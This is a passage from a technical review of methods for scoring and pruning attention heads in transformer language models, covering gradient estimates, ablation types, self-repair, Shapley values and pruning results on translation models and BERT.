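Errors in the gradient estimates matter more for pruning than for finding important heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared these estimates with full measurements for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The linear correlation was 0.983 and the two top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, but the rank correlation was only 0.60. A few heads with large effects can produce a high linear correlation even when the rest are poorly ordered. Pruning starts from the bottom of the ranking, where the estimates agree least with the full measurements.

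The reliability of gradient estimates also varies between models of the same kind. Their correlation with measured effects was 0.946 in one robot-control model and 0.089 in another, according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026).

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tended to recur across prompts for the same task. On factual recall, a correction learned from a small set of exact measurements cut the error of average effects by 75–79%. A researcher could probably correct gradient scores for pruning in a similar way, by zeroing heads one at a time on a few texts and using the results to adjust the scores on many more.

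### Projecting the output onto the answer

A simpler way to include direction is to ask how far a head pushes the model toward one answer rather than another. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector in the final matrix, and the model gets a token's logit by taking the inner product of that vector with the final residual stream. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the vectors of answers $a$ and $b$, the logit projection of a head is

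$$\Delta = (u_a - u_b)\cdot z$$

This formula ignores the final normalization, or treats its scale as fixed. A positive value means the head pushes directly toward $a$. It has the same form as the gradient estimate, but with a fixed vector in place of the gradient. The formula needs no backward pass and doesn't vanish when the model is confident, but it leaves out everything later layers do with the head's output.

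The early head in the study by Janiak and colleagues shows how a logit projection can mislead. For a prompt about a cupboard that ended with "either on the top or on the", the projection suggested that the head made "bottom" more likely relative to "top". But the projection stayed about the same when the researchers gave the head unrelated text, so the apparent preference for "bottom" didn't come from the prompt. Later heads were also removing most of this head's output.

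Measuring only a head's direct effect on the logits is sometimes enough. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), logit projection and gradients worked about equally well for choosing heads to change a model's behavior. Choosing half the heads at random worked much worse. Because the test selected so many heads, it provides little evidence about their exact ranking.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much the sign of a contribution matters, using single feed-forward units and single entries of head outputs instead of whole heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. A ranking by absolute size therefore includes many components that count against the predicted token, and removing them can make that token more likely.

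Oskin also removed 64 components from a 12-layer model and divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all the other logits. This ratio was 5.5 when components were ranked by signed contribution, 3.2 by absolute contribution and 2.7 by activation size. The measure favors the signed ranking, which selects components for their effect on the predicted token's logit. But that logit fell by only 42–50% of the amount predicted from the signed contributions, because the remaining components changed their outputs after the removal.

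### Size, direction and both together

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) compared size and direction by ablation. Their model was a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs written to make a language model ignore its instructions. Their influence score for a head is

$$S = \Delta \times C \times \alpha$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit projection toward "injection", $C$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha$ is the layer's share of the total attention contribution. The projection already grows with the length of the output, so the score counts size more than once.

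The researchers removed the six top-ranked heads under each criterion, once for correctly detected attacks and once for correctly accepted harmless prompts. The table shows how far F1 fell from its original value of about 0.912. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Prompts used to choose the heads | Influence score | Logit projection alone | Contribution alone |
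|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected attacks | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Correctly accepted harmless prompts | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

The combined score found the heads whose removal did the most damage in one group, and the logit projection alone did so in the other. All the drops were small, at most 1.5 percentage points. The experiment did not compare these results with removing six random heads, so it doesn't show how much better than chance any of the criteria is.

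A head can be prominent on one group of inputs but matter mainly for another. Removing the heads chosen by logit projection on harmless prompts made the classifier miss 273 more attacks and correctly accept 47 more harmless prompts.

### Gradient rankings on reversal and sorting

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradients with ablation in tiny transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had 16 heads and four feed-forward networks, and Ye tested the models on longer lists than those used in training. The rank correlation between a component's gradient size and the accuracy lost by removing it averaged 0.72 on reversal but only 0.27 on sorting, where it ranged from -0.18 to 0.64 across training runs.

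This is weaker evidence against the gradient score of Michel and colleagues than it seems. Ye measured the size of the gradient with respect to the weights, without multiplying by the head's output, and compared components across layers. On the sorting task, the weight gradients of heads were more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last. Dividing each head's score by a layer total, as Michel and colleagues do, would remove much of that difference.

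The joint removals also raise doubts about the one-at-a-time ablations that served as the standard. On sorting, Ye removed pairs of components that ranked far higher by gradient than by ablation, and accuracy fell by an average of 25.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for pairs that ranked far lower by gradient than by ablation. The results varied a lot between runs, but removing one component at a time had probably underestimated the importance of components that could stand in for each other.

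In another comparison, removing high-gradient components one at a time caused an average loss of 3.1 points, while removing them together caused a loss of 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. But Ye divides the joint loss by the average loss from one component instead of the sum of the individual losses, so part of the ratio reflects how many components Ye removed.

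### Adding attention entropy

Choi and colleagues combine the gradient score with the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its attention widely. After rescaling both measures to run from 0 to 1, they define

$$\mathrm{HIES}_i = a\,\hat I_i + (1-a)(1-\hat E_i)$$

where $\hat I_i$ is the gradient score, $\hat E_i$ is the entropy and $a$ sets the balance. Heads with concentrated attention get a higher score and are more likely to survive pruning. The table gives average results for BERT on eight language-understanding tests, where the full model scored 86.80.

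| Heads removed | HIES | Gradient score | Most concentrated heads first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.50 | 86.42 | 86.01 | 85.67 |
| 30% | 85.20 | 84.47 | 73.64 | 79.59 |
| 50% | 81.43 | 79.50 | 66.44 | 69.82 |

The combination gained 0.08 points at 10% pruning and 1.93 at 50%. More than half of the larger gain came from one test, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. Choi and colleagues also tuned $a$ for each task and pruning level, so HIES had an adjustable setting that the gradient score lacked.

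A head that puts nearly all its attention on a sink has very low entropy, so the entropy term in HIES raises its score, while the sink score marks the same head for removal. The baseline that removes concentrated heads first beat random removal at 10%, perhaps because some of those heads attended mostly to BERT's separator tokens. It did much worse than random at 30%, presumably because it had begun removing heads that concentrate on useful words.

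### Choosing a score

| Score | What it needs | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output norm | A forward pass | How much a head writes | Misses direction and sensitivity |
| Gradient score | A forward and a backward pass, with correct answers | Estimated change in loss from zeroing one head | Large outputs, confident predictions, heads that can replace each other |
| Logit projection | A forward pass and the answers to compare | Direct push toward one answer | Ignores what later layers do |
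| HIES | The gradient score, attention weights and a tuned balance | Estimated change in loss, with a bonus for concentrated attention | Can protect sink heads |

The output norm is the practical choice for skipping heads while a model is running, because it needs neither the correct answer nor a backward pass. The gradient score is better justified for permanent pruning when labeled examples are available, since it estimates the loss that the engineer wants to keep low. Logit projection suits the narrower question of which heads write a particular answer into the residual stream.

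It makes more sense to use the norm and the gradient score together than to choose one. A low gradient score makes the first-order term small, and a short output usually keeps the quadratic term small too. Heads that score low on both are the best candidates for removal, but two such heads may still do the same job, and neither score measures this overlap.

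## What removing a head can and cannot show

Researchers check importance scores by removing heads and measuring how much the model's performance drops. The result depends on what they substitute for the head's output and on how the rest of the model responds. If performance doesn't drop, the head may have contributed nothing, or other parts of the model may have compensated for its removal.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

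Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. It tests whether the model can do without everything the head adds, including any part that is the same on every text. An engineer needs this test before deleting a head.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This keeps the constant part and removes whatever varies, so it tests whether the model needs the head's information about the particular text.

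Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on some other text. The head does produce this vector, but the vector carries information about the wrong text. This tests whether the prediction gets worse when the head's output doesn't match the input.

The three can differ widely for a head with a large constant output. For example, a head's projected output might be (10, 1) on half of all texts and (10, -1) on the other half.

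| Ablation | Replacement | Average squared length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 101 |
| Mean | (10, 0) | 1 |
| Resample | (10, 1) or (10, -1) | 2 |

In general, if the output has mean $\mu$ and an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$ from that mean, the three values are $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2$, $\sigma^2$ and $2\sigma^2$. Only zero ablation removes the constant 10, which later layers may rely on. The output norm also measures distance from zero, so this head scores high even though a constant could replace nearly all of its output. Researchers have tried this replacement for weak heads in Meta's OPT models.

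In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose mean ablation to keep such constants, after zero ablation gave them noisy results. They studied how GPT-2 small predicts which of two names comes next. For example, if a text says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They averaged over similar sentences with three unrelated names, so the replacement still contained the information that a name should come next, but not which name. Averaging over the original sentences would also have kept the information that one name appears twice, which the model uses to find the answer.

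Zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places each replacement on a scale where +1 is the component's normal value, -1 is its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, the neutral value is 4. Setting the activation to 0 puts a true statement at -4, far past the value for a false one, and a false statement at +4. This makes every statement look extremely false instead of removing the signal.

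### Zeroing the wrong numbers

A programming mistake can matter more than the choice of replacement. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for head ablation and found that it zeroed a head-sized block of numbers in the attention layer's output, after the output projection. Each of those numbers is a sum over all the heads, so the program removed a small part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head in place. The correct method zeroes the head's numbers before the projection.

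Huang compared the two methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of four random words, for example by predicting "stone" after "apple river chair stone. apple river chair". Huang measured the drop in the log-probability of the right word. Across heads, the correlation between the two methods was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001. If the code has this bug, a published list of important heads could therefore be almost meaningless without anything in the results looking odd.

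Accuracy would have hidden much of the damage from removing heads. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but it got none right in a second task, adding two numbers up to 20, so its accuracy there couldn't fall. When accuracy is near 100%, a head can matter a good deal without changing the top answer. The average log-probability of the right word on the copying task was -0.83, or a probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which would bring the probability down to about 0.29, and the right word could easily still be the model's first choice. The multiple-choice results of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues have the same weakness, because they count only changed answers.

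Huang chose the top five heads on 100 examples and measured their effect on another 100, so that chance in the selection wouldn't inflate the result. The 0.412 comes from the second set. Huang also drew five heads at random 1,000 times, which gave an average drop of 0.029, and then drew 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five, which gave 0.051. No draw produced as large a drop as the chosen heads. The layer-matched control was important because four of the five chosen heads came from the first two layers, where removing any head might be harmful.

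It is less clear that these heads are specialized for copying. Removing them hurt copying by 0.139 more than it hurt addition, but about 8% of random sets matched or exceeded that difference. In a larger run of 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, the difference was clearly larger for the chosen heads than for the controls. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the harm may come from removing a constant that later layers rely on for every task. Mean ablation would test that.

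### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Even a correct ablation can underestimate a head's importance, because removing the head changes the residual stream, and the outputs of later parts of the model change in ways that partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this compensation or self-repair.

Wang and colleagues found by accident that other heads can compensate for removed ones. They had identified three "name mover" heads that attend to the right name, "Mary", and copy it to the end of the sentence. On average, the model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three name movers reduced this margin by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now wrote the right name into the residual stream.

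Before the removal, four of the backup heads already behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, which raises both logits and leaves the margin between them unchanged. A head like these two can have a large output and no measurable effect on the task.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later tested the same circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the summed damage from removing each head alone.

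Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the model might learn to have backups for those parts.

### Compensation in other models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't require dropout. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. In each test, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer pushed toward the model's original answer.

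After a removal, a later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than before. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of this recovery in earlier layers, and by layer 23 of 32 the feed-forward networks accounted for almost all of it.

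Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed single heads, by resample ablation, on ordinary training text. They defined compensation as

$$\text{compensation} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

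Researchers found that models in several families compensate for the removal of many late-layer heads. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied enormously from one token to the next. For the same head, the model might restore almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another. An average such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct an ablation result for a particular head and text.

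#### The part due to normalization

Some of the compensation needs no other head or neuron to respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change for a head with nothing after it but this normalization:

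$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the factor by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. Other components seem to have replaced more than half of the head's contribution, although their outputs have not changed.

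Across many layers, this rescaling restored roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it helped most, removal shrank the factor 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and always with zero ablation. Zeroing a helpful head in the last attention layer could even raise the correct token's logit.

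Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalization. Their figure and Rushing and Nanda's measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues removed the signal from one or two neurons that distinguish true statements from false ones and tracked how particular later components responded, while Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads and measured the effect on the logit.

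### Taking over the work, or opposing it less

Much of the evidence for "backup" components, which start working when a head is removed, is also consistent with later neurons partly cancelling the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The 0.7 difference looks like compensation, even though no other component has taken over the head's work.

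Rushing and Nanda found neurons of this kind. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neuron that did this varied from text to text.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair generally. They varied the strength of a signal in four instruction-tuned models and measured how much 81 later components contributed to the model's verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. A spare that switches on only after a failure would give a flat line and then a sudden rise. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same roughly linear pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. But they chose the 81 components because their weights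 favored or suppressed words for true and false, so we can't tell from this sample how common such opposition is in a model as a whole.

The name circuit seems to contain both kinds of compensation. As well as name movers and backups, it has two "negative name movers", which write against the name they attend to. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured how much the effect of removing one group of heads depends on another group. It reports that, per pair of heads, the name movers interact 6.8 times as strongly with the negative heads as with the backups under mean ablation, and 5.3 times under zero ablation. There are four times as many backups as negative heads, so the ratios for whole groups are only about 1.7 and 1.3. Reduced opposition is therefore the larger effect, but the backups matter too. Gong and colleagues confirmed the backups' role by removing the name movers and holding a set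 of likely backups at their original outputs, which made the margin fall sharply.

Layers also often oppose each other when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the layer before it wrote. The average cosine between neighboring layers' contributions was about -0.2. The next layer opposed a contribution more when they strengthened it, but often wrote in the removed contribution's direction when they removed it, most strongly in early layers. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so its name circuit may be a poor guide to how newer models compensate.

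Weaker suppression from the heads that suppress copied words can offset only so much of the loss from removing other heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten of Pythia-410M's information-retrieving heads, one after another. With each removal, the backup heads responded more and the suppression weakened, until it was almost gone by the tenth. Any further loss would have weakened the answer unless the backups could make up for it. This is one way that pruning a few heads can look safe even though pruning a few more would do real damage.

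### Inactive heads and duplicate heads

Removing only an inactive head or only a duplicate head has little effect on the model's performance. The inactive head adds nothing the model needs on that input, while the duplicate does something useful that another head also does or can take over.

In a hypothetical layer with three heads, heads A and B both output (3, 0), and head C outputs (0, 0.01). A later layer uses only the first number of their sum, capped at 3, so either A or B alone is enough.

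| Measurement | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output norm | 3 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Loss when removed alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when removed after A | n/a | 3 | 0 |

Single ablation gives all three heads a score of zero, so someone who trusted it would delete all three and lose the function. The gradient score is also zero, because the sum is 6, well above the limit of 3, and a slight change in A or B has no effect.

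Scoring heads by output norm marks C for removal and keeps A and B. Either A or B could also be removed, but keeping both is a better mistake than deleting both, because it wastes some computation but preserves the function. A low count of small-norm heads is therefore little evidence of how much duplication a model contains.

In practice, components usually overlap only partly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives an example from the part of GPT-2 small that compares years, though the components are feed-forward networks rather than heads. Removing one network lowered the model's margin by 0.374, and removing another lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops.

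A backup head that is inactive until the main head is removed causes a different problem for the norm. Its output is small in the intact model, so it gets a low score. Deleting it is harmless as long as the main head stays, but it makes the main head harder to remove later. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a useless head. They construct two heads for which all three are identical, although one becomes important once the main head is gone. The result applies to the output norm because the norm depends only on the activation.

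Scoring again after each removal would help, because a backup head that becomes active should then have a larger output. The dynamic skipping of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues already does this to some extent, since it scores each layer after zeroing heads in earlier ones. But it can't restore an early head if the head that could have replaced it is missing later.

### Removing one head to test another

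Gong and colleagues measure the overlap directly. They start with a set of heads $\mathcal{S}$, such as the three name movers, and score every other head $u$ by how much more it matters once that set is gone:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } \mathcal{S}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigned high probability. In the three-head example, with A as the starting set, B's effect rises from zero to a large value, while C's stays at zero.

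On GPT-2 small, this score ranked a random one of the eight documented backup heads above a random one of the other 133 heads with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered this probability to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. So the score depends on which heads are removed, not just on the model being damaged.

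The method requires two initial runs of the model, plus two for each candidate head. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, that would be about 2,050 runs over the chosen texts for one starting set. This is feasible, but the researcher needs to know which heads to start from. Searching a whole model for duplicates would require repeating the procedure with many starting sets.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, a way of dividing credit in game theory, avoids the choice of a starting set. Imagine adding heads to a model one at a time in random order. A head's Shapley value is the average improvement when it joins:

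$$\varphi_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\big[V(S \cup \{h\}) - V(S)\big]$$

where $S$ contains the heads that joined before $h$ and $V$ is the model's performance with those heads alone. In the three-head example, A contributes 3 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 1.5. B also gets 1.5 and C gets 0. Unlike single ablation, the Shapley value separates the duplicates from the inactive head.

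It still doesn't show that one of the duplicates can be removed. Deleting A raises B's value to 3. With ten interchangeable heads, each would get only 0.3, and all ten might rank near the bottom. Deleting them together would do as much damage as before, so an engineer would have to recalculate the values as heads are removed.

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) applied Shapley values to XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads that they had trained further on only English examples. They wanted to find heads that interfere with other languages. Shapley values suit this because a harmful head gets a negative value, whereas the gradient score of Michel and colleagues discards the sign.

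Exact values would require testing $2^{144}$ (about $2 \times 10^{43}$) combinations of heads. Held and Yang instead sampled random removal orders and tested each combination on 512 examples. They stopped each order once fewer than half the heads remained, and stopped sampling a head once it was very probably not harmful. Stopping each order early makes duplicates look less important. A head's duplicate is already missing in about a quarter of the samples instead of half, so A's value in the example would drop from 1.5 to about 0.75.

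They then removed only the heads with negative values, between four and nine for each language, without further training. The table shows average accuracy over 15 languages on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Every method removed the same number of heads.

| Heads removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Random | 70.1% |
| Lowest gradient scores | 74.1% |
| Negative Shapley values | 75.2% |

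So removing the right few heads improved the model. On a second task, labeling parts of speech, the method removed no heads for seven of 13 languages. For Chinese it removed 18 and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 62.6%, although removing 18 at random also raised it, to 55.3%. These results support using Shapley values to find harmful heads. They are much weaker evidence about duplicates, because Held and Yang removed so few heads, and the ones they removed were harmful rather than redundant.

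Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, uses a much cheaper approximation that never measures the model's performance. It records which position each head attends to most on 500 math problems and calculates the entropy of that position, which is high when it varies a lot. The score adds half the mutual information between the head and every other head in its layer:

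$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i} I(i;j)$$

After Bouchaffra pruned the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads, perplexity on the problems rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random pruning. When less than about 12% of the heads were pruned, random pruning was sometimes better.

The plus sign seems to be a mistake. Mutual information is high when two heads attend to the same positions, so the formula gives a head a higher score for resembling others. Under the paper's general definition, the pair term should be the joint entropy minus the two separate entropies, which is $-I(i;j)$. Two identical heads with an entropy of 6 would then get 3 each, adding up to their joint entropy of 6. The published formula gives them 9 each.

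The score may beat random pruning simply because it indirectly identifies attention sinks. A head that always attends most to the first token has zero entropy and zero mutual information with every other head, so it gets the lowest possible score. Bouchaffra compares the method only with random pruning, so the experiment can't show whether the pair terms help.

### Scoring heads by their combined output

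Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, take a more direct route from the output norm to a joint score. They measure how much a layer's output changes when a set of heads $R$ is removed. Writing $z_a$ for the projected outputs of head $a$ at all positions, strung together into one long vector, the average squared change is

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \sum_{a\in R}\mathbb{E}\lVert z_a\rVert^2 + \sum_{\substack{a,b\in R\\ a\neq b}}\mathbb{E}\,[z_a\cdot z_b]$$

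The first sum contains only squared output norms, measured after the projection. Ranking heads by norm ignores the second sum, which is positive when the removed heads write in similar directions and negative when they cancel.

The method removes one head at a time, always choosing the one whose removal adds least to the squared error, given the heads already removed. Suppose four heads output 2, -2, 1 and 1 along the same direction, and two must be removed. Ranking by norm removes the two 1s, which changes the layer's output by 2, a squared error of 4. The step-by-step method removes a 1 and then the -2, for a squared error of 1. Removing the 2 and the -2 would give no error, but the method misses this pair because removing either one first gives a squared error of 4, while removing a 1 gives only 1.

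Xu and colleagues added up the absolute values of the terms and found that the terms for pairs of heads made up more than 60% of the total in most layers of LLaMA2-7B. This is weaker evidence against scoring heads separately than it seems, because a layer with 32 heads has 992 pair terms and only 32 squared norms. If the heads had equal norms, cosines of 0.05 in magnitude would put the pair terms above 60%. Positive and negative terms can also cancel in the real error, which a sum of absolute values ignores.

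The pruning results are better evidence. Xu and colleagues removed both attention heads and feed-forward channels from LLaMA2-7B, using their method with and without the pair terms. The unpruned model averaged 61.4% accuracy on seven tests.

| Share pruned | Measure | Without pair terms | With pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Average accuracy | 52.1% | 54.9% |
| 30% | Perplexity on WikiText2 | 10.40 | 9.73 |
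| 30% | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | 31.11 | 33.18 |
| 50% | Average accuracy | 40.9% | 44.9% |
| 50% | Perplexity on WikiText2 | 22.94 | 18.18 |
| 50% | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | 72.63 | 67.95 |

The pair terms raised accuracy by three to four percentage points on five of the six measures. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from the heads, since the feed-forward channels changed too. The extra computation is modest. The method needs activations from 128 text samples and one table of pair terms per layer, which engineers calculate once before deploying the model.

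Its joint score only partly solves the problem of duplicates. Heads A and B write the same vector, so removing both gives a squared error of 36, four times the error of 9 from removing one. This correctly makes the method less likely to delete both. But the score still assigns an error of 9 to removing the first, even though that does no harm because the later layer needs only one copy. The score also compares heads only within a layer, so it can't detect duplicates in different layers, such as the backups in GPT-2 small that sit in later layers than the name movers they replace.

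## How many heads pruning studies removed from translation models and BERT

The claim that many attention heads are redundant goes back to two papers from 2019. Recent work still repeats it, including *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), which cites Michel and colleagues. Michel and colleagues removed heads from trained models and changed nothing else. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) kept training their models with a penalty that encouraged switching heads off, so the other heads could adapt.

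Only pruning without retraining shows whether the trained model depends on a head, since other heads can change during retraining to compensate for its removal. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) makes the same distinction. It also warns that if the remaining heads change a lot during retraining, they no longer correspond one-to-one to the heads of the original model.

### Removing heads without retraining

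Michel and colleagues used an English–French translation model with 288 heads, split equally among the encoder, the decoder's self-attention, and the encoder–decoder attention through which the decoder reads the source sentence. They also used BERT, which has 144 heads, fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Michel et al. (2019) removed a translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time. The full model's BLEU score was 36.05, and only eight removals changed it significantly (p < 0.01). Four of those eight raised the score, and the largest drop was 0.53 points. At this threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests, so most of the eight effects are probably real. The other 88 heads may still be useful, since removing one of two duplicate heads would change little. The effects partly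 carried over to text from another domain, where the damage from removing each head correlated with the damage on the original test set at above 0.5.

Michel and colleagues then cut one layer at a time to its single best head, leaving the other layers intact. In BERT, this made no significant difference in any layer. In the translation model, they chose the best head on one test set and measured the result on another, and the cut made no significant difference in half of the 18 attention layers. Cutting the last encoder–decoder layer to one head, however, lowered BLEU by 13.56 points on the first test set and 18.89 on the second, perhaps because the decoder can't attend to the source after this layer. The experiment doesn't show that either model could run with one head in every layer at once.

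To prune heads across the whole model, "Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" ranked them by gradient score and deleted 10% of the total at each step. It could delete about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply after that. On a two-way sentiment test, up to 60% of BERT's heads could be removed before such a drop.

Ranking heads by gradient worked better than ranking them by the measured damage from removing each one alone, even though the gradient only estimates that damage. One likely reason is that most of the measured BLEU changes were too small to distinguish from chance, whereas the gradient score averages effects on the loss over many texts.

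Heads come to differ in importance during training. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German–English model at different stages of training. After one or two epochs (passes through the training data), the damage grew in proportion to the share of heads removed, which suggests that the heads were about equally important. From epoch 10 onwards, the researchers could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the BLEU score. This is a looser standard than "no noticeable loss", since a model scoring 30 would lose 3 to 4.5 points. The change during training fits a later finding by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues that almost no heads in OLMo-2-7B were inactive early in pretraining.

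### Letting the model adapt while heads switch off

Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by its own gate $g_i$, a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the input sentence. They wanted to penalize the model for the number of nonzero gates, called the $L_0$ norm. Gradient descent can't minimize this number directly, because it drops by 1 when a gate reaches zero and is flat everywhere else.

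Their solution was to make the gates random during training:

1. For each batch of text, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 for each head, from a distribution whose parameters $\phi_i$ the model learns.
2. It stretches the range slightly past both ends, for example to run from -0.1 to 1.1.
3. It sets anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1. A draw of 0.05 becomes -0.04 after stretching and then 0, so the head is off for that batch.

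The result is called a Hard Concrete distribution. Each gate now has a definite probability of being exactly zero, and that probability changes smoothly with $\phi_i$. The penalty is the expected number of open gates:

$$L_C = \sum_{i=1}^{h}\big(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\big), \qquad L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda L_C$$

Three gates with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being zero give a penalty of 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.5, which is multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, closing a gate that was always open lowers the weighted penalty by 0.1, so the total loss falls only if the translation loss rises by less than that.

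Training started from a finished translation model. By the end, nearly every gate was almost always open or almost always closed, so the researchers could fix each one at 1 or 0 for testing.

In their main experiment, Voita et al. (2019) put gates only on the 48 encoder heads and froze the decoder so that it couldn't compensate for the heads they removed. On English–Russian news, they removed 38 heads and lost 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, they removed 44, leaving only four, and lost 0.25 BLEU. When they put gates on all 144 heads of the news model, they removed 86 and lost about 0.25 BLEU.

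#### The roles of the surviving heads

Before pruning, Voita and colleagues identified three kinds of specialized head. Positional heads give their largest weight to the previous or next word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads attend to a grammatically related word, such as the subject of a verb, considerably more often than a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance. The third kind attends mostly to the rarest words in the sentence, and every model had one such head in its first layer.

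These heads tended to be pruned last. In the subtitle model, all the roles were still present when 17 of the 48 encoder heads remained. With fewer heads, some roles moved to other heads. For instance, positional heads also began to track grammatical relations. The gates therefore show which functions the encoder needs, but they don't show that the deleted heads were useless, because the remaining heads had partly taken over their functions.

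### The same model with and without retraining

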